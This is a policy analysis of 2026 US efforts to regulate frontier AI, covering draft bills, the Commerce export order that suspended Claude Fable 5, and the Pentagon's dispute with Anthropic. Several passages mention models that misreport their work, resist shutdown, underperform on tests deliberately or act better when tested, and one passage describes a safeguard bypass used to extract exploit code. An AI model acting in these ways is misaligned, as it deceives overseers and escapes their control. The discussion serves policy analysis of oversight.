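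The trigger fits internal deployment even less well. A company might use an unreleased model to do most of its AI research, and an evaluator might find that the model sometimes gives false accounts of its work. The worst danger would be that the model helps build a successor nobody can control. Loss of control is one of the listed causes, but the disaster might be a year away and would come from a different model, so Commerce would struggle to show that this model posed a near-term risk.

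It is also unclear whether the court could stop such work. According to Baker Botts, the court's power covers a model's "release or use", which might include internal use. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* says the power covers release or deployment, but that the ban on action by other agencies extends to development and internal use. If both points are right, nobody in the federal government could halt the research.

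The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by explicitly covering development and internal use. Its trigger may also be broader than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or damage. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A developer would object that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless, and a court might agree.

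Like SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, both triggers cover only casualties and damage, so these powers would do little directly to prevent a concentration of power.

### OpenAI's capability thresholds

Under both of these bills, the government has to show that a model is dangerous. In November OpenAI proposed a principle that would instead require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. The principle would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. At the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

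The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. If nobody could tell whether a new model would resist being shut down, Commerce would lose its case under Anthropic's draft and the developer could continue, whereas OpenAI's principle would require the developer to stop. But OpenAI describes shared standards and doesn't say who would enforce them. A regulator could use them to block a model only if a legislature gave it that authority.

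A legal threshold also needs a metric, and OpenAI's main candidate is perplexity, which is lower for better models. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pN to the N words that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pN)^(−1/N). For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, meaning the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

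Perplexity has an advantage over most tests, which stop being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly. But it would be hard to use in a law:

- Models divide text into different units, so a regulator would have to convert their scores to a common scale. It would also need secret test texts, because a model scores too well on a text it saw in training.
- Perplexity mostly reflects the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later training can make a model much better at research or hacking without improving its perplexity.
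- A company could stay on the permitted side of the threshold by deliberately making its model's predictions worse.
- Nobody knows what level of perplexity corresponds to a dangerous model.

The obvious alternatives have problems too. A regulator can estimate computing power before training begins, but as methods improve, developers need less of it to reach the same ability. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so if developers learned to train a dangerous model with less computing, Congress would have to amend the act to cover it. Tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, come closest to measuring the danger, but they can't be run until a model exists, and the model might deliberately do badly on them. A workable law would probably use computing power to decide which developers must be tested, and the test results to decide what safeguards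 they need.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in its proposal, since it would like rivals to bear the same burden it bore when it paused training in September. The proposal may still be right, because the race models discussed earlier suggest that a company can take more precautions if its competitors must take them too.

### Should a company need permission before release?

Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed Jayapal's framework, comparing AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which have long had to meet public requirements before doing business. The comparison is strongest where a mistake can't be undone. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. With prior approval, officials also don't have to notice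 a danger and win a legal argument while the model is in use.

One objection is that tests can't prove a model safe. If a model passes all of n independent tests, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.03%, so a model that performed a million tasks a day could fail at 300 of them. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

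Supporters can reply that drug regulators also approve products on limited evidence. Those regulators require trials, restrict who can take the drug and watch for side effects. An AI regulator could likewise begin with a small release and require continuous monitoring. This answers the concern well for ordinary failures, which become rarer as developers find and fix them. It is less convincing for a model that hides its intentions, because passing more of the same tests would only make officials more confident in it. Officials would need to examine training records and test safeguards with unannounced attacks, as a good auditor would.

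Another objection is that requiring approval helps established companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand long delays. Lawmakers can limit this advantage by exempting smaller developers, as the FRONTIER Act does for its continuous assessments. Jayapal would also stop companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure those systems run on, so that cloud and chip companies could not control the models that depend on them.

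The greater danger to the balance of power may come from the government. An administration that had to approve every release could delay companies that criticised it and favour those that helped it. Under Jayapal's framework, the largest companies would also have to persuade Congress to grant and renew their charters, so they would have a strong reason to spend money on its members. Published criteria, deadlines and court review would leave less room for favouritism. Officials would also have fewer opportunities for favouritism if they held only an emergency power than if every model needed a permit.

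Critics also doubt that officials know enough to decide whether to block a model. The June draft would have given the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years. OpenAI's median researcher uses coding agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. At that rate, $100 million a year would cover fewer than 170 people, even if none of it went to salaries. The FRONTIER Act would license outside evaluators to do most of the technical work. That would help, but evaluators are also scarce, and the Secretary would still need people able to judge whether a warning was right.

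For a government that expects superintelligence, the most important objection is that a check at release comes too late, because an intelligence explosion would begin during internal deployment. The European Union's power to keep models off its market has the same limitation. Lawmakers could instead require a check before training or before extensive internal use. A check before training would have to rely on the company's plans, security and monitoring, because there would be no model to test. Officials could test the model itself before extensive internal use, so that is the better time for a compulsory check, but none of the five proposals requires one then.

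### What voters want

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the elections of 3 November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that candidates who took a hard line against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat.

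Estimates of how much AI mattered to voters depend on the question asked. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Both can be true because a voter can consider data centres a major factor and still care most about prices. AI probably changed fewer votes than the NBC figure suggests, though more people care about it than Cygnal's figure suggests.

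Opposition to data centres is also different from support for blocking models. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and in the NBC poll 76% of voters said they would oppose a new one in their community. These voters may be worried about electricity bills, their jobs or AI itself, so the results don't measure support for letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model.

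National polls cover AI more directly, but in general terms. In the AP-NORC poll in September, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times (2026), *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Roughly eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. In an earlier Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans (Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

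None of these questions is about a specific policy. Someone who wants AI under human control could support California's disclosure law, the FRONTIER Act or Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. To measure support for letting the government block a model, a pollster could ask, for example, whether the Secretary of Commerce should be able to suspend a model for 45 days before a court reviews the decision.

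Support might fall if pollsters mentioned the costs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and more wanted to slow it down. A candidate can promise both slower AI and a lead over China, but an official deciding whether to suspend the best American model may have to choose.

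### Money, the president and the states

The AI industry tried to influence the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours regulation. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. That should make members of Congress less afraid of defying the industry. But lobbying may be more effective once Congress starts working out definitions and thresholds, which few voters follow.

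The FRONTIER Act had made little progress by the autumn. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unless the bill passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Trahan may then go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues report that she has been rewriting the bill to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and he has not yet agreed to her changes.

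Democrats cannot pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, that would be 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

Trump seems unlikely to sign these bills. He has dismissed calls to slow AI development as the work of "negative forces" and encourages companies to police themselves. In March his administration told Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The charter authority Jayapal proposes would plainly conflict with that. The FRONTIER Act might be easier for him to accept, because it works through the Commerce Department and leaves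 the decision to a member of his cabinet. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he handles AI.

The dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws could defeat a bill that both parties otherwise like. Technology groups want one national standard because different state rules make compliance expensive. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override in the June draft a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum for state laws into a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Some Republicans also object, including Chip Roy, a conservative representative from Texas, who called federal override a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

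The administration has also tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and by June the effort had stalled in the courts.

The FRONTIER Act's override of state law is narrower than the one in the June draft but has no three-year limit. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says it is aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In return, state attorneys general could receive incident reports and enforce the federal disclosure and audit duties, but they could not issue emergency orders. The override could therefore replace several state regulators with one Secretary of Commerce who is unwilling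 to issue such orders. Trahan's new version would reduce this risk by overriding only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Anthropic took a similar view in June, writing that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law.

Congress is most likely to agree on disclosure and audits. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support these measures. AP lists independent evaluation, incident reporting, transparency and federal safety standards among the leading proposals for the new Congress. The power to block a model has fewer declared supporters, although the Senate negotiations show that some senior Republicans will consider it.

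In June 2026, despite Trump's opposition to new limits, his administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. It did so without any of the hearings, deadlines or published findings that the FRONTIER Act would require.

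## The June 2026 export-control order against Claude Fable 5

### From launch to shutdown and back

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and routed its users' questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that defend software and networks. The programme included about 200 firms, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

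At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give foreign nationals access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence from his department. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That night Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

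On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking twelve questions about his authority and evidence. Meanwhile Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with Lutnick, and chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use the model again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5, which had been available to the public for three days before it was taken offline, returned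 on 1 July after almost 19 days.

### How one letter shut down a model

Export controls cover goods, software and technical knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department usually publishes a list of controlled items and the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence. It can also write privately to a single company to require a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security notes that officials have used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports no known earlier case in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model.

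Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. One is a regulation aimed at military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation fits the order badly, because the order barred a Canadian programmer as well as a Chinese intelligence officer. Lutnick also didn't explain how the models would help anyone's military intelligence.

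The order could apply to people inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful residents don't count as foreign nationals, so Anthropic would have needed to know each user's immigration status. An internet address shows only a user's approximate location, and many people used Fable 5 through other companies' software, which sent their requests to it automatically. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so the company could comply only by turning the models off for everyone.

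A nationality rule is therefore an unreliable way to stop a model. The order worked as a worldwide ban only because Anthropic knew little about its users. A developer that had already verified its users' nationalities could have kept serving Americans, and some companies now have a reason to build such checks. The order would also do little to prevent an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's foreign researchers lost access for two weeks, but the order did not prevent its American researchers from using the models to build better ones.

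Using a model over the internet probably doesn't count as an export, because customers see only the model's answers and never its weights or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on many of Fable 5's answers, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of using. But as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs, even though engineers can partly reconstruct source code from them. Commerce would have a better case for controlling access to the weights, which are the technology itself. A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

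Anthropic had little formal protection. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that Lutnick's letter gave no specific reasons and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company may have had some informal warning, since Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked it to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so Anthropic would have had to show in court that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Its best products would have been unavailable during the case, which made negotiation more attractive.

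### The evidence about the safeguards

The government feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the hacking ability of the underlying model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) supports this concern, describing Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way past the safeguards that led Fable 5 to identify several flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

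Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he was asked about a Wall Street Journal story that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the story, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for these assessments.

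Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. When it tested other models, several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. If this is right, the order did not keep the reported capability from China, because a Chinese model already had it. Anthropic also argued that no company can make a model completely resistant to such bypasses, and that developers would have to stop releasing new models if a narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall.

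These tests are good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, but they don't show how much further a determined attacker could have taken the technique. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5, and that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this gap closed before the model returned. Without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell whether Commerce followed its experts' advice or acted before it had any.

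Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and reported that it stops the technique in more than 99% of cases. But if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker, and it also monitors accounts for repeated attempts. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

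The dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had agreed on how serious a bypass must be before a government should act. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a bypass on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. A legislature could use a scale like this as a trigger for blocking a model, but the companies are designing the test officials would use to judge them, so someone independent would need to set the threshold.

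### The executive order and the settlement

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5 and ten days before Lutnick's letter, that set up a voluntary system for examining models before release. According to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), the administration had abruptly withdrawn an earlier version when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing. That draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

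The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30. It works as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, leads a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. Its director decides which ones are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building would qualify.
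3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access, so that they can strengthen their defences first.

Agencies had 60 days to design this system, until 1 August. When Fable 5 came out, they had not set a threshold or finished a procedure for Anthropic to follow. Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Ten days later Lutnick required a licence for two new models. This did not breach the order, because he used a separate statute and Trump had left agencies' existing powers intact. But the administration had told developers it would not create a licensing system and then applied one to a single company.

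The settlement brought the two policies together. In his letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, without giving details. Anthropic's public commitments four days later were more specific:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, selected agencies will get earlier access to the models and their safeguards, with Anthropic's staff to help them run tests.
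- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about serious bypasses and misuse, and let it test the fixes.
- It will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic did not promise a fixed period of access or agree to wait for permission. Yet Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* reports that Lutnick wrote on X that his department and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic says the US government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and the order came anyway. Early access protects a company from a sudden ban only if officials have to raise objections during the test.

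The threat of another letter now supports the voluntary system. Kessler told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. OpenAI had already adapted. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for caution, but it made the decision while its main rival's best models were offline. A government can gain something close to blocking power this way without passing a law, which is a clear example of soft nationalization.

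### The Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic

The administration had already used national-security powers against Anthropic in February and March. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had not previously treated these limits as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

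That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control. At a meeting on 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said he would otherwise label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

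More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he made formal designations under two statutes. Anthropic (2026) says in its court brief that it did not receive one of the determinations until 19 March. The company challenged the designations in separate courts, with conflicting results so far.

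On 27 August a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a weak case for the designation, which officials set out in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivering it to the Pentagon, but later dropped the main part of that argument, because the company has no such access. The judge noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond in advance and misused the statute. But she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

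The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one in Washington covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, because it thought Hegseth had acted over the failed contract talks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority excused the lack of prior process because the matter was urgent, noting that the war with Iran began within days.

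The designation in force bars Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but doesn't ban them across the whole government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Full courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this court to grant it because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

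| | Commerce's letter | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export-control law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| The government's complaint | Users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic was untrustworthy and might interfere with Claude | Anthropic might train Claude to refuse military tasks |
| Outcome | Withdrawn on 30 June | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September, rehearing requested |

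### Speed, expertise and due process

Executive powers let the government act faster than most bills in Congress would likely allow. Lutnick stopped Fable 5 three days after its launch, without new legislation or a court hearing. A government facing a truly dangerous release might need to act that fast. But by the time Lutnick acted, companies had built the model into their products. Officials could have caused much less disruption by raising the same objection before release, when nobody depended on the model.

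Neither episode gives much confidence in how the government used technical expertise. The members of Congress had asked whether Commerce had skipped the statute's interagency and public-notice process for emerging technologies. Kessler said that no other department had reviewed the June decision and that the law did not require such a review. In the Pentagon case, officials relied on a claim about access to Claude that they later could not defend. Someone who knew how the Pentagon had installed the model could have corrected that claim quickly.

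Urgency can justify acting before a hearing, but it doesn't explain why officials gave so few reasons afterwards. Lutnick could have sent Anthropic a written summary of the danger on 12 June and published a version without the technical details within a week. This would not have kept a dangerous model online any longer, and it would have let other developers learn what to avoid and let Congress compare Fable 5 with the models the government left alone. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the settlement but saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the episode.

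### Safety powers used for other ends

In March the government objected to Anthropic's restrictions on Claude, and in June it objected that the company's restrictions on Fable 5 were too easy to bypass. These positions are compatible, since a government can want strong safeguards against foreign hackers and none that limit its own armed forces. But together they give officials a reason to punish a company whether its safeguards are strict or weak.

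The appeals court's reading of the supply-chain law makes this problem worse. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so by this standard nearly all of them "manipulate" their products. The Pentagon can then choose which to designate. In its petition, described in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, Anthropic argues that the judges turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers "every government contractor". A developer that sells to the military may now hesitate to train a model to refuse dangerous requests.

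The evidence of an improper motive is much stronger in the earlier dispute than in the June order. In the earlier dispute, a judge found retaliation after examining the government's own records, although two appeals judges disagreed about the parallel designation. No court has made such a finding about the June order, and the administration also held back OpenAI's model, which suggests it was not simply pursuing a grudge against Anthropic. But the earlier dispute made the June order harder to trust, and the secrecy left the public no way to check it. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei for the Pentagon and signed the memorandum, is designing the task force's incident-warning system, and companies may tell him less if they expect him to treat disagreement as disloyalty.

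### The case for and against the government

The best defence of the June order rests on what officials knew on 12 June. Anthropic had released a model that, by its own account, had exceptional hacking ability, and only safeguards kept the public from using it. A well-qualified group had got past those safeguards. Nobody could be sure within a few days how far the technique went, and a pause could be reversed, unlike a successful attack on a power grid or a bank. Congress had given the government no power designed for such a case, so Commerce used the closest one it had. The controls ended after 18 days, and Anthropic closed the gap in its safeguards and agreed to closer testing of future models.

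A similar argument supports the Pentagon. An army can't plan an operation around software that may refuse to take part, and voters elect a president, not Anthropic's executives, to decide how the country fights. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth also tried to stop defence contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

Critics of the June order can say that the reported danger already existed in weaker models that remained on sale, and that the ban took a defensive tool away from organisations using it to repair their software. The legal theory was doubtful, and the order's target was far wider than the foreign intelligence services that the regulation describes. Officials had also helped test the safeguards before launch. On the public evidence, a pause of a few days while experts checked Amazon's report was defensible,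 but keeping Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks without a published reason was not. The longer shutdown might be easier to defend if CAISI's assessment showed that the technique went further than Anthropic says.

The order probably reduced the risk of catastrophe only slightly, mainly through the improved classifier and the promise of earlier testing. It showed that the executive can stop a commercial model within hours, at least when the company cooperates. Its effect on the balance of power is more worrying, because officials can use the same kind of letter against a developer they dislike without having to explain why. Using the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened, would have gone further, because the government would have been telling Anthropic what to provide as well as what to withhold.

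## A national project: how a government could take over development

A government that blocks one model leaves its developer free to build another. If it wants to decide what companies build, how fast and for whom, it has to take over part of development itself. It could do so in four ways:

- Soft nationalization. The state steers private companies through contracts, security rules and threats. After the June order against Anthropic, for example, the company agreed to give federal agencies earlier access to its models.
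- Public ownership. The state holds shares in the companies, as it has in the chipmaker Intel since August 2025.
- A merged project. Companies pool their researchers and computers and run the work, but the state sets the goals. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worked partly like this. The Army directed it, while companies such as DuPont built and ran plants.
- A state laboratory with a monopoly. The government owns the facilities and the law forbids anyone else to do the same work, as with American nuclear technology after 1946.

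Proposals often don't distinguish clearly between these forms. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission wanted to give long-term contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, although the name suggests a state laboratory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that some kind of government project would begin by 2027 or 2028. He expected companies to join more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

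R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) links the latest calls for nationalization to Anthropic's warning that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. The free-market think tank opposes all such calls, including plans for the government to buy shares.

The US government's nearest equivalent to a merged project is the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD are putting more than $1 billion into it, and the government was expected to add $100 million, according to iXBT's *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026). The programme doesn't develop frontier models, and the companies still decide what to train and release.

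### Public stakes in AI companies

The Trump administration has announced 43 deals for shares or rights to buy them, worth about $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. In the largest chip deal, the government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel and received no board seat. Trump said "I might" when asked about similar investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, in a TIME interview quoted in CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*).

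A stake of that size would give the public some of the profits but little control. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have both. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time tax on AI companies, paid in shares, that would give the public half of each company. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) puts the threshold for the tax at $200 million in annual sales. The American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, explains that the bill would override company rules on issuing new shares. To give the public half, a company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, which would halve every existing owner's percentage.

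A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000.

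Half the votes would be enough to stop other shareholders from electing directors the commission opposed. But shareholders don't normally vote on whether to start a training run, so the commission would have to work slowly through the board. The dividend also complicates Sanders's aim of letting people slow AI down, because voters would receive money from AI companies every year and a pause that lowered profits would cost them directly.

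Sam Altman met Sanders in June and told him he supported public equity but not a 50% stake, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership in AI* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). Sanders's bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Even if Democrats controlled Congress, it would face a presidential veto and probably a lawsuit on the grounds that the tax is a seizure of property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. The government is far more likely to acquire a small stake by agreement, but that would do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

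### What the Defense Production Act allows

For a merged project, the president would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize federal contracts for materials and services needed for national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title VII can protect companies from antitrust suits when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement, which would help rival laboratories share their research.

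The act doesn't let the president seize a company. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

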